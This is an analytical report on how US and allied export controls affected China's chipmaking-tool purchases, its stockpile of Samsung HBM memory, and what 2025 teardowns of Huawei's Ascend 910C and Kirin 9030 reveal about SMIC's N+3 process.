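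ASML's unit sales are harder to interpret. China's share of the immersion lithography machines that ASML sold rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. After Dutch controls cut Chinese orders for the more advanced NXT:2050i and 2100i to zero, orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled. Chinese buyers said they wanted the 1980i for older chips, and it suits 28-nanometre plants, but SMIC can also use it to make 7-nanometre chips. Outsiders can't tell whether buyers were stockpiling machines or expanding production without knowing which plants received the machines and what they make there.

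Overcapacity blurs the distinction further. An etcher that sits half idle in a subsidised plant isn't in storage, but its owner could move it to an advanced line later. Moving and recalibrating machines takes time and disrupts the plant that gives them up, so Patel and colleagues go too far when they argue from this that regulators should treat all Chinese chip plants as interchangeable. Still, China's boom in building plants for older chips leaves it with a reserve of useful machines, even if nobody intended to create one.

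### The gap between American and allied controls

The rise in lithography prices peaked in the second half of 2023 and then levelled off. That timing fits the delay between the American controls and the matching Dutch and Japanese ones.

When the US publishes a new control, Chinese buyers learn which machines American officials consider most important, and so which ones they will probably ask Japan and the Netherlands to restrict next. American suppliers have to stop selling by the compliance date, but Japanese and Dutch suppliers can continue until their own governments act. Patel and colleagues say that in many cases this takes six months or never happens. In the meantime, they say, Chinese companies order years' worth of equipment and Japanese suppliers charge extra for fast delivery.

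The first such interval lasted more than six months. Washington issued its controls in October 2022, Japan began requiring licences in July 2023, and the Dutch restrictions took full effect in January 2024. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that China imported $1.1 billion of Dutch lithography equipment in December 2023, the last month before the Dutch deadline, almost 1,000% more than a year earlier. The total would have been higher if ASML had not cancelled some shipments at Washington's request.

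Buyers probably ordered much of this equipment long before it arrived. Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) attributes ASML's high Chinese sales to a backlog, and a lithography machine can take a year or more to be delivered. A buyer who waits for news of a control before ordering may not get the machine in time. A delay in the rules therefore helps buyers most with tools that suppliers can build quickly and with orders already in the queue.

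The evidence of a rush in late 2024 is much weaker. TrendForce's customs figures imply that China imported about $6.6 billion of Japanese tools in the first half of 2024 and $7.7 billion in the second. The American threat to control Japanese and Dutch sales gave buyers reason to hurry, but ordinary expansion could also explain an increase of only 17%. ICT Business' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China* puts China's share of ASML's machine sales at 47% in the third quarter of 2024, barely above the 46% that Caixin Global gives for the same quarter of 2023.

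There was no obvious rush to buy during the next gap either. The new Dutch controls on measuring and inspection tools began four months after the American rules, yet imports from Japan in the first half of 2025 were 2.9% lower than a year earlier, and China accounted for only 24% of ASML's revenue in the first quarter. These totals could hide a rush for a few kinds of measuring machine. Buyers may also have seen no need to hurry, since they had little reason to expect Japan or the Netherlands to copy most of the new rules.

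### Buyers that Washington listed later

Patel and colleagues estimated in October 2024 that Huawei's network of chip plants would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools that year, 27% more than in 2023. That would make the network, which spent almost nothing in 2022, the world's fourth-largest buyer. More than half of the equipment came from American companies. The estimate implies about $5.7 billion for 2023, so most of the growth since 2022 came before the 2024 leaks. Huawei's plants matter for advanced chips, but their extra $1.6 billion in 2024 explains little of the $13 billion rise in SEMI's total for the whole country.

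Sales records confirm that American toolmakers had equipped some of these plants before the December rules, which is the strongest evidence that the tool controls came late. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn Qingdao, which BIS listed in December 2024 for their links to Huawei, were each among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024.

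From fiscal 2023 to fiscal 2024, Lam's sales to Chinese companies already under US restrictions fell by about $900 million, while its sales to the wider group that was under restrictions by February 2025 rose by $2 billion, to $3.7 billion. The committee suggests that new companies were taking the place of blacklisted ones. Some of the increase may instead have come from CXMT, which was rapidly expanding its ordinary memory business. The committee counts CXMT as restricted because it is on a Pentagon list, although it isn't on the Entity List.

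Companies under restrictions also kept buying, in some cases with permission. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024. BIS refused 22 and approved 110, probably for less advanced tools. American sales to restricted companies fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million, but those of ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled, to $4.2 billion. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam and Applied, but ASML has no American competitor in lithography, so not all of this increase was business taken from American companies.

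Patel and colleagues say CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be added to the Entity List. It had still not been listed when the House committee reported in October 2025, so it could go on buying and avoided the shortage it had prepared for. CXMT evidently put much of the equipment into use, since Patel and colleagues estimate its capacity at a little over 250,000 wafers per month in September 2025, compared with the 200,000 that DigiTimes reported for 2024.

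### Purchases after the rules took effect

If Chinese firms had mainly bought tools ahead of need in 2024, their spending should have dropped in 2025. TechInsights predicted a drop to $38 billion, and SEMI also predicted a contraction after three years of heavy investment. But spending was $49.3 billion, only 0.5% lower than in 2024, according to SEMI (2026). Silverado's *China's Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* uses customs data and reports that imports rose 4% to a record $51.1 billion.

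This weakens the case that the 2024 figure was mostly stockpiling, but it doesn't rule stockpiling out. Chinese firms still had reason to fear further controls in 2025, so they may have kept stockpiling. It does show that the December 2024 rules did not reduce China's total purchases. But the rules were meant to restrict advanced production and left most sales to older plants legal, so a high total doesn't prove that they failed.

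Records by seller give limited evidence of the rules' effect. China's direct imports of chip tools from the United States fell by more than 34%, to about $2 billion, while imports from Singapore reached $5.7 billion and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion, according to a Nikkei analysis in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. Imports from the three countries together rose from under $10 billion to about $11 billion. American toolmakers have large factories in both Singapore and Malaysia. Applied, Lam and KLA still sold China nearly $19 billion of equipment and services in fiscal 2025, compared with roughly $20 billion the year before. Shipping the most advanced tools from Malaysia no longer avoids the rules. Most of these sales were therefore of tools, or to buyers, that the rules didn't cover, unless the sellers had licences or broke the law.

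Restricted buyers may have felt more of an effect. Early data for 2025 show ASML and Tokyo Electron selling somewhat less to restricted Chinese companies than in 2024, though still more than in 2022. The House Select Committee on the CCP had figures only up to March and April, and could not tell whether sales had fallen permanently or only been delayed. China's share of ASML's sales then rose from 27% in the second quarter to 42% in the third (Taipei Times, 2025), but that figure isn't broken down by Chinese company.

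China's share of the toolmakers' revenue is falling, largely because other customers are buying more. Tool spending in 2025 rose 90% in Taiwan and 26% in South Korea. China's share of ASML's sales fell from 36% to 29%, but total sales grew by 15.6%, so sales to China fell only from about €10.2 billion to €9.5 billion. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* says that sales of its older type of lithography machine in China were stronger than expected. ASML now expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, and Tokyo Electron has forecast a drop to around 35%. These forecasts deserve some caution, because ASML's chief executive had expected China to account for a little over 25% of machine sales in 2025, but the share was 33%.

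Growth in other markets weakens the toolmakers' warnings that losing China would ruin them, but it doesn't refute those warnings, because the companies still sell to China. Patel and colleagues note that Lam lost perhaps its largest customer to the 2022 controls and recovered within a year. But Lam appears from the House data to have recovered partly by selling to other Chinese companies, so its recovery is weak evidence of how it would cope without the Chinese market.

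### Parts, service and missing tools

The day after the announcement, Welch and Schneider suggested that stockpiling might already have made the rules "partially obsolete". One reply is that stockpiled machines are worth much less without spare parts, repairs and compatible new equipment. Rhodium Group reported that American negotiators had made disrupting service a central aim, betting that Chinese yields would fall to critically low levels without foreign help.

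That bet has only been partly tested so far. American engineers have needed a licence to service China's advanced chip plants since October 2022, yet SMIC has continued to make 7-nanometre-class chips, though losing American help may have lowered its yields. Patel and colleagues thought that under a much stricter policy, which also covered Dutch and Japanese machines and service, existing plants might be "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months". The December rules exempted both countries, and neither agreed to withdraw its engineers.

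In 2023 and 2024, ASML applied several times for US licences to send items to SwaySure, SiEn and its own repair subsidiaries in China. BIS had approved none of the applications that the House committee saw. But most ASML exports to China don't need American approval, and news reports described major upgrades under way at its Beijing repair centre. Restricting parts and service could in principle limit the use of stockpiled tools, but the rules as written did not cut off enough service to do so.

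The argument about missing tools has more support. Making a chip requires more than a hundred different tools, and a company can't stock up on tools for a process it hasn't yet developed. According to Patel and colleagues, by September 2025 CXMT had not installed the tools it needed to convert ordinary memory lines to HBM, despite years of purchases. That gap may not last, because Japanese suppliers could still sell CXMT leading equipment for making the vertical connections through an HBM stack.

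Chinese toolmakers are also supplying more of their home market. CSIS estimated their share at 9.6% in 2023, while the research firm Bernstein put it at 15%. Tom's Hardware has since put it above 30%, and American Affairs expects that by 2028 every new Chinese plant could use domestic machines for half of its tools. Lithography is the main exception. ASML's chief executive said in October 2026 that Chinese lithography makers had not made significant progress, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). He has an interest in telling investors this, but the House committee had also found a year earlier that China had no commercially viable lithography machine, even of the older deep ultraviolet type. Chinese plants can increasingly replace worn-out foreign etchers with domestic ones, but they still depend on foreign machines and service for lithography.

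## Estimates of the memory stockpile

HBM is easier to stockpile than chipmaking tools because it needs no spare parts or visiting engineers. Chinese firms bought millions of stacks before the ban took effect. The usual estimate is 13 million, enough in theory for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. But nearly all the published numbers come from one research firm, SemiAnalysis. Its best-known claim, that 7 million of the stacks arrived in the last four weeks before the ban, is hard to reconcile with Samsung's production capacity.

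### Leaks and purchases in 2024

Chinese firms began buying more HBM months before any specific leak. *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024), a Reuters report that Dawn reprinted on 6 August, cites unnamed sources who dated the increase to early that year. American commentators first named HBM as a logical next target at about the same time. The buyers included Huawei, Baidu, Tencent, satellite manufacturers and a chip design startup called Haawking. They mostly wanted HBM2E, and Samsung was the natural seller because Micron had kept its HBM out of China since 2023 and SK Hynix was concentrating on newer generations. One source said that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024.

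The first detailed leak came on 31 July. *U.S. weighs new restrictions on China's access to AI memory chips* (2024), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Central Maine, said Washington was considering a ban on HBM2 and everything newer from all three suppliers, possibly as soon as August. Reuters repeated the details the same day. The final rule has nearly the same scope, apart from a narrow exception for HBM2, but it did not come out until December, so buyers who had hurried to beat an August deadline could keep buying through the autumn. By the time Hawkins reported in late November that the package would restrict memory, buyers had known the likely terms for four months.

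The first detailed leak came about four months before the rules were published, but critics often describe the warning as longer. In ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, an interview from spring 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis complained that the government had "telegraphed" the ban for nine months. Nine months before publication, in early March 2024, officials had given only general hints.

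The rules published on 2 December added little about the ban's scope, but they gave buyers a firm deadline 29 days away. Samsung still could not knowingly sell to Huawei, but Patel and colleagues say it sold memory to other Chinese customers, who passed it on to Huawei.

### How analysts arrived at the figures

Samsung doesn't publish its HBM shipments to China, so outsiders have to infer them. They can multiply the company's revenue by China's estimated share and divide by a price per stack, or they can start from factory capacity and estimate how many stacks each wafer yields. They can also count finished AI chips and multiply by the number of stacks in each, though that misses memory still in storage.

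Estimates of the stockpile's size are sensitive to the assumed price of memory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, assumes $15 per gigabyte when it estimates purchases after the ban, or $240 for a 16-gigabyte stack. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) values 7 million stacks at over $1 billion, or a little more than $140 each. The same revenue implies about two-thirds more stacks at the lower price.

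SemiAnalysis had already put the total at 13 million stacks by the time of the ChinaTalk interview. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues said that Samsung had directly supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million, including 7 million between the announcement and enforcement of the ban, and that the rest came through other suppliers and methods of shipment. They did not show how they calculated any of these figures. Later writers have reused them in slightly different forms.

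| Source | Estimate | What it describes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | 13 million | Huawei's stock before the ban | SemiAnalysis |
| Patel and colleagues | 13 million, of which 11.4 million directly from Samsung | Foreign HBM that China obtained | Their own estimate |
| AI Frontiers | 6 million, then 7 million more | Purchases from Samsung before and after the rules came out | Apparently the SemiAnalysis figures |
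| Epoch AI | More than 10 million | Chinese firms' stock before the ban | Starts from 13 million |

Epoch AI's figure starts from the same 13 million stacks, according to its footnotes, though it seems more cautious. AI Frontiers' two numbers also add up to 13 million, but it attributes all of them to Samsung, while SemiAnalysis attributes only 11.4 million directly to Samsung. SemiAnalysis's numbers imply that Samsung supplied 4.4 million stacks before the final rush, compared with AI Frontiers' 6 million. Most likely, someone subtracted the 7 million stacks supplied during the rush from 13 million instead of 11.4 million. The agreement among these sources therefore adds almost no support for the original estimate.

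Sources also differ on what the 13 million figure counts. Patel and colleagues wrote in September that China had "procured" 13 million stacks, which could include memory that Huawei had already put into chips during 2024. Epoch AI treats the figure as the stock on hand at the time of the controls. The two readings differ by perhaps 2 million stacks, and the estimate of when the memory ran out depends largely on which one is used.

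There is some evidence of hoarding that doesn't depend on SemiAnalysis's count. In December 2024 Wang, in *Export Controls and HBM*, estimated that Chinese AI chips used only about 1% of the world's HBM that year, although China provided 20% of Samsung's HBM revenue. If Samsung's share of the market was still near its 2023 level of 38%, then China was buying 7–8% of the world's HBM by value:

0.20 × 0.38 ≈ 0.076

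Its share by volume was probably even higher, because it bought mostly an older, cheaper generation. These numbers are rough, and the 1% looks low beside SemiAnalysis's estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024. Still, purchases exceeded use by so much that a good deal of the memory must have been stored.

### Whether Samsung could have shipped 7 million stacks in a month

TrendForce (2024) expected Samsung to have capacity for 120,000 wafers of HBM per month at the end of that year. An HBM2E stack covers about 110 square millimetres, so a standard 300-millimetre wafer holds roughly 580 memory dies of that size, and a typical stack needs eight. I-Connect007's *HBM3e Production Surge*, which relays TrendForce's research, puts HBM yields at around 50–60%. Taking the middle of that range:

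580 × 0.55 / 8 ≈ 40 stacks per wafer

120,000 × 40 ≈ 4.8 million stacks per month

That is Samsung's output for all customers, and it is well short of 7 million. Samsung had earlier planned to reach 140,000–150,000 a month by then, according to TrendForce, which would raise the total to about 6 million. HBM2E was an older product and probably had better yields. But even at an 80% yield, Samsung would have had to give Chinese buyers a full month of its entire HBM output.

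In January 2024, Samsung expected its more advanced HBM to make up 90% of sales volume in the second half of the year, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics "HBM Sales Volume Sets Record"*. In July, it was aiming for HBM3E alone to reach 60% in the fourth quarter. Samsung's trouble satisfying Nvidia upset those plans and may have freed more capacity for HBM2E, though surely not all of it.

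Samsung also couldn't have made the extra memory in response to the announcement. HBM takes more than two quarters from wafer start to final packaging, according to TrendForce (2024), so Samsung must have begun nearly everything it shipped in December by about June, before the first detailed leak. Shipping 7 million stacks in four weeks would therefore have required several million already in stock. Samsung may have had that many, since Patel said its older memory had few buyers outside China, but it doesn't report HBM inventories separately.

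Samsung's revenue gives some evidence of a late surge. Its HBM revenue in the fourth quarter was 1.9 times that of the third, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung earnings sink amid slow transition to AI chips* (2025). Samsung credited HBM, among other products, for record fourth-quarter memory revenue, and TechPowerUp, reposting TrendForce's figures, reported that Samsung's HBM shipments were concentrated toward the end of the year. But Samsung was already planning for a steep rise in July, when it told investors to expect HBM sales to grow three- to fivefold in the second half. It also said that fourth-quarter HBM revenue was slightly below its expectations, partly because of geopolitical issues. The shortfall makes an unplanned windfall from China seem unlikely, though Samsung may have already included large Chinese orders in its forecast.

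At $240 each, 7 million stacks would have brought in about $1.7 billion. Samsung's total DRAM revenue, including HBM, was roughly $11.2 billion that quarter. It fell by 19% to $9.1 billion the next quarter, mainly because Samsung could no longer sell HBM directly to China and was shipping much less HBM3E, according to TrendForce (2025). Losing $1.7 billion of Chinese sales would leave at most about $0.4 billion of the $2.1 billion drop to be explained by the fall in HBM3E. Samsung could therefore have sold 7 million stacks in the quarter, especially if the price was lower. How many of them it shipped in December can't be determined from quarterly accounts.

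Estimates of China's share of Samsung's sales fit less well. The Edge Malaysia's *Samsung warns of slow AI chip sales in 1Q* (2025) cites analysts who put the share at about 20%, the same as Wang's figure for 2024. At $240 a stack, Samsung's 11.4 million stacks would be worth $2.7 billion. If that was 20% of its HBM revenue for the year, the total would be nearly $14 billion, more than its entire DRAM business took in during the fourth quarter. Some of these numbers must be wrong. Some of the stacks may date from before 2024, or the average price may have been closer to $140. The 20% may also be too low, since Wang wrote before December's sales could be known.

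Patel and colleagues give two different periods for the 7 million stacks. They place the exports in the "1-month gap" before enforcement, then write that Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter". AI Frontiers repeated the one-month period. The quarter is much more plausible, though 7 million stacks would still have been about half of what Samsung could make in three months at the middle yield. If the figure does cover October to December, many of the stacks had left Korea before the rules came out, and the four-week compliance period did less damage than critics suppose.

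### What the stock could supply

The Ascend 910C carries eight stacks, so the arithmetic behind the usual estimate is simple:

13 million / 8 ≈ 1.6 million chips

7 million / 8 = 875,000 chips

Both results assume that every stack ends up in a working 910C. Huawei loses some memory when it joins stacks and logic dies in a package, because a failure at that stage can ruin all of them. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work, which lowers the totals to 1.3 million and 700,000 chips. It also assumes that Huawei got only 80% of the memory, in line with its share of Chinese AI computing power. Huawei would then have 10.4 million of the 13 million stacks, enough for just over a million finished 910Cs.

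The older Ascend 910B has one logic die and four stacks, so either model needs four stacks per die. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. Those dies would need at least 11.6 million stacks, over a million more than the 10.4 million Huawei would have under Epoch AI's assumptions. By these estimates, Huawei had slightly too little foreign memory to use all its TSMC dies.

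The memory is much less useful for Huawei's newer designs. Epoch AI describes the stock as largely eight-layer HBM2E with 16 gigabytes per stack. The Ascend 950DT, the high-bandwidth version of Huawei's 2026 chip, has room for only four memory stacks. Even its smaller version has 96 gigabytes of memory and moves about 4 terabytes per second, so each stack must hold 24 gigabytes and deliver about 1 terabyte per second. Four HBM2E stacks would provide 64 gigabytes and less than 2 terabytes per second, even if Huawei redesigned the chip to accept them.

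Any stockpiled memory left after 2025 could therefore go only into more 910Cs or similar older chips. Each 910C needs two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the dies in the 950 are about 400. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, so any HBM2E that Huawei paired with SMIC's dies instead of TSMC's required SMIC to make a product that it produces less efficiently.

### When the stock ran out

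Patel and colleagues expected China to run short by the end of 2025, as its stock of foreign HBM ran out. In Epoch AI's model, the stock runs out somewhat later, during 2026.

Epoch AI starts with Huawei's 10.4 million stacks and subtracts the memory used to make about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025. Those chips hold 6.1 million stacks, and packaging losses raise the amount used to 7.6 million. That leaves 2.8 million at the start of 2026, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

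This calculation leaves out most of the chips Huawei made in 2024. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends that year, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If all the rest were 910Bs, the two years' chips contain about 7.9 million stacks. With Epoch AI's allowance for packaging losses, Huawei would have used 9.8 million and had only about 600,000 left, enough for 60,000 chips. So if the 13 million includes memory that went into chips throughout 2024, the stock was nearly gone by the end of 2025, as SemiAnalysis predicted. If all of it was still in storage in late 2024, Epoch AI's date is more accurate.

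Some foreign memory still reached China after the ban. Epoch AI estimates, with high uncertainty, that this memory saved enough of the stockpile to make another 150,000 910Cs in 2026, or 430,000 altogether.

Even on this higher estimate, the stock was too small to last until Chinese memory was ready. Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei used about 550,000 stacks a month from late 2024 to the end of 2025. At that rate, 10.4 million stacks would last about 19 months, until roughly mid-2026, and the extra foreign memory would add about three months. In late November 2026, Downing reported that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume. Huawei could make the stock last longer only by building fewer chips that needed it. It did shift much of its 2026 production to the Ascend 950PR, which Epoch AI thinks uses a slower kind of memory.

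No published count confirms that the HBM2E has run out, but signs of a shortage have multiplied. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that Huawei raised the indicated price of the 950DT by 20–50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Its rival Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20–30%. In November, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own memory for its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT. A broker in Shenzhen said that a unit of HBM3E now sold for about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier.

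Memory has become more expensive everywhere, so the ban can't explain all of these increases. They also involve newer chips that could never have used the HBM2E stockpile, so they are better evidence that China is short of modern HBM than that the old stock has run out.

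## What teardowns found inside Chinese chips of 2025

In 2025 laboratories took apart two Huawei chips that bear on the December 2024 rules. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip that year, contained logic dies from TSMC and stockpiled memory from South Korea. The Kirin 9030, a phone processor, was made on SMIC's newest process, which packs transistors about as tightly as a TSMC process several generations old. The Kirin is better evidence of what SMIC can make, because the 910C mostly shows what Huawei had obtained from abroad.

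### How a laboratory identifies a chip

A teardown laboratory buys a finished product, strips the packaging off the chip and photographs the silicon. It then cuts thin slices through the die and measures them under an electron microscope. The most useful measurements are the spacing of the transistors and of the wires in each layer above them. Each manufacturing process has its own combination of these dimensions, which usually identifies the maker and the process. Identification is harder when two processes are alike, and Heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* repeats a claim that N+2, SMIC's previous process, closely copies TSMC's N7.

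Teardowns can often identify memory by its markings. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports the first public teardown from SemiAnalysis's own laboratory. Ahmad and Wagner found ordinary Samsung phone memory in the Kirin 9030 Pro. In the more expensive Pro Max, some packages had Samsung memory and others had CXMT memory. They used X-ray scans to infer the size of the CXMT dies, which fitted a known CXMT process, and dated the packaging to early November 2025.

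Teardown analysts can misidentify parts of a chip. In one slice of the Kirin, the SemiAnalysis team mistook a block of on-chip memory for an unusual kind of logic, and identified it correctly only after testing its chemical composition.

### Foreign parts in the Ascend 910C

On 3 October 2025 TechInsights, a research firm in Ottawa, said it had examined several samples of the 910C. It concluded that TSMC had made the logic dies, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). It also found HBM2E from Samsung in one sample and from SK Hynix in another.

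In the statements Bloomberg quoted, none of the three suppliers denied making the parts. TSMC said the dies appeared to match one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had since stopped making and shipping that chip. SK Hynix said it had ended all transactions with Huawei after the US restrictions of 2020. Samsung said it had no business relationships with "entities outlined in the regulations". Neither memory maker's statement rules out sales to other companies that then passed the stacks on.

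TSMC has an interest in describing the dies as old, but if that is right, it made them all before the December 2024 rules came out. The memory is harder to date, because the teardown doesn't show when or how Huawei got these stacks. HBM2E is an old generation, which fits the accounts of stockpiling, but smugglers also brought some HBM into China after the ban. The SK Hynix memory is a mild surprise, because SemiAnalysis attributes most of the stockpile to Samsung, but a few samples can't show how much SK Hynix memory Huawei had.

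Teardowns also can't show what share of 910Cs used TSMC dies. Patel and colleagues say Huawei got dies for its Ascend chips from both TSMC and SMIC, and Tom's Hardware has described photographs of an Ascend 910B die that allegedly came from SMIC. Still, Patel and colleagues judge that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the TSMC dies.

Huawei's 2025 output is poor evidence of what China can make under the December 2024 rules, because Huawei assembled much of it from foreign parts it obtained before the rules took effect.

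### How TSMC came to make Huawei's dies

The US cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, and TSMC says it has not supplied the company since the middle of that September. US rules also required TSMC to get a licence before making certain advanced chips for any Chinese customer. Huawei got around both restrictions through an intermediary. Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company, ordered a die that matched the one in Huawei's Ascend 910B and, according to Bloomberg, did not disclose that it would resell the dies to Huawei. Sophgo has denied any business relationship with Huawei.

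Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, put the number of matching dies at nearly three million, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2025). Patel and colleagues put it at 2.9 million. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* gives a figure of more than 2 million from government officials, which is compatible with the other two because it is a minimum.

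Heim also argued that TSMC should have refused the order even without knowing about Huawei, because the chip was designed for AI and the customer was headquartered in China.

The arrangement came to light in October 2024, when a TechInsights teardown found a TSMC die inside an Ascend 910B. TSMC notified the Commerce Department and suspended shipments to Sophgo. Within weeks the department ordered TSMC to stop sending Chinese customers AI chips made at 7 nanometres or better, starting on 11 November, as The Star's *US orders TSMC to halt shipments of chips for AI to China* (2024) reported. The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company without the long rule-writing process.

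On 15 January 2025 the US government followed with a general rule, the "Foundry Rule", under which contract chipmakers such as TSMC work from a list of approved chip designers. CSIS thought the rule would probably keep Chinese AI firms from using TSMC's advanced production, even through shell companies, but worried that an approved designer might be tempted to order on Huawei's behalf. The government also added Sophgo to the Entity List that month.

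Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, but as of April 2025 the government had taken no public action against it. Some reports have overstated the consequences. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*, for example, says the company "got fined $1 billion".

The gap may not be fully closed. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC has also made server processors for Huawei on a 5-nanometre process, and that Huawei still gets network switch chips from TSMC through shell companies. In June 2026 two US senators asked the administration to stop contract chipmakers from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, according to *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (Taipei Times, 2026).

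All this evidence concerns the controls on contract chipmaking and how well TSMC and the government applied them. The HBM ban restricts memory sales, so it could not have stopped TSMC from making logic dies. TSMC had already stopped shipping those dies by the time BIS announced the ban.

### The Kirin 9030 and SMIC's N+3 process

Huawei introduced the Kirin 9030 in its Mate 80 phones in late 2025 and disclosed few technical details. In December, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the chip's manufacturing process as SMIC's N+3, the successor to N+2. Ahmad and Wagner published detailed measurements six months later. Epoch AI believes SMIC also uses N+3 for the Ascend 950, an AI chip.

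Ahmad and Wagner give N+3 a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. Nobody counted the transistors. Their measure is a weighted average of two common circuits, 60% a simple logic gate and 40% a circuit that stores one bit. Designers build both from standard cells laid out in rows, so the result depends mainly on the height of a row and the distance from one transistor gate to the next. The gate spacing is 57 nanometres on both N+3 and TSMC's N6. The rows are 228 nanometres high on N+3 and 240 on N6, which has a density of 107.7:

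107.7 × 240 / 228 ≈ 113.4

SMIC's 5% lead over N6 is thus due to a 12-nanometre difference in row height. N+2 had rows 252 nanometres high and a gate spacing of about 63 nanometres, so the same method gives it a density of about 93.

| Process | Million transistors per square millimetre | A chip that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | about 93 | Huawei Kirin 9020 |
| TSMC N6 | 107.7 | MediaTek Helio G99, for budget phones |
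| SMIC N+3 | 113.4 | Huawei Kirin 9030 |
| TSMC N5 | about 138 | Huawei Kirin 9000, from 2020 |
| TSMC N3P | about 224 | Nvidia Rubin |

Huawei's 2025 flagship phone chip uses a less dense process than the chip TSMC made for Huawei five years earlier. N3P, which Nvidia uses for its newest AI chips, is about twice as dense as N+3, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to keep roughly that lead through 2030. The N3P figure comes from Epoch AI, and the N5 figure is Ahmad and Wagner's approximate equivalent.

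SMIC also needs more complex patterning to reach its density. The finest wires on N+3 repeat every 32.5 nanometres, which requires multipatterning that divides the original printed spacing by four. The matching wires on N6 repeat about every 40 nanometres and need only a division by two.

Chips made on SMIC's N+3 process are also far less efficient than the best phone chips. The Kirin's fastest core draws 4.5 watts. One of Apple's low-power cores scores 20% higher on a standard test of whole-number arithmetic while drawing only 1 watt. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the gap partly to the process and partly to Huawei's core designs, so the gap doesn't measure SMIC's process alone.

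SMIC's N+3 process shows that the company was still improving a year after the December 2024 rules, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the new tool controls worked. Chip cross-sections don't show which machines printed a layer or when SMIC bought them. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC had stocked up on lithography machines before the Dutch controls, and by March 2025 SMIC was already working with Huawei on a process beyond N+2. SMIC may well have developed N+3 largely with tools that the rules came too late to block.

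### Why sources call N+3 both 7 nm and 5 nm

Before the teardown, observers guessed that the Kirin's process was 5 nanometres, 6 nanometres or an improved N+2, because SMIC had published no roadmap giving a nanometre figure for it. CSIS had referred to SMIC's coming "5 nm node" in March 2025, months before anyone could measure a product.

Sources still describe N+3 differently after the measurements, partly because they compare different things. TechInsights called N+3 a scaled version of SMIC's 7-nanometre-class technology and found it "significantly less scaled" than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described its performance as "approaching 5nm-class". Ahmad and Wagner call it third-generation 7-nanometre. Epoch AI calls it a 7-nanometre process in one passage and "5–7 nm equivalent"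 in another.

N+3's density fits the 7-nanometre label better. It is 5% denser than N6, an improved 7-nanometre process, but about 18% less dense than N5. Wire spacing alone gives a very different impression, because N+3's finest wires are spaced about 10% more tightly than those in Intel's latest laptop processors. Ahmad and Wagner put this comparison in their title but describe it as cherry-picked.

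Huawei's own figures are harder still to compare. TechNode (2026) reported that in September 2026 Huawei introduced the Kirin 9050 Pro, which stacks two layers of logic, and said this raised density from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. That is nominally higher than N3P's density, but Ahmad and Wagner point out that Huawei counts the transistors in every layer above a given area, so stacking raises the figure even if SMIC's process hasn't improved. Averaged over two layers, 238 is 119 per layer. Even Huawei's starting figure of 155 is well above the 113 that Ahmad and Wagner measured for N+3.

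### Volume and yield

Measurements from a few samples can describe a process well, because a factory uses the same process for every wafer on a line. They are much less useful for estimating each supplier's share of a product's parts, as the mixed memory in both the 910C and the Kirin shows. Identifying the process may also become a less reliable way to tell who made a chip. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, at the government's direction, so a future N+3 die might come from a different company's factory.

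Teardowns also can't measure yield, because laboratories see only dies that worked well enough to sell. A Kirin 9030 looks the same under the microscope whether SMIC threw away one die or ten for each one it shipped. The number of patterning steps suggests that yields are a problem, but it doesn't show how low they are.

Nor does success with a phone chip show that SMIC can make AI chips economically on the same process. The Kirin covers about 140 square millimetres, while each logic die in the Ascend 950 covers about 400. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, yield drops exponentially with area. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of the Kirin dies work. The yield for a die the size of the Ascend's would then be

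0.5^(400/140) ≈ 0.14

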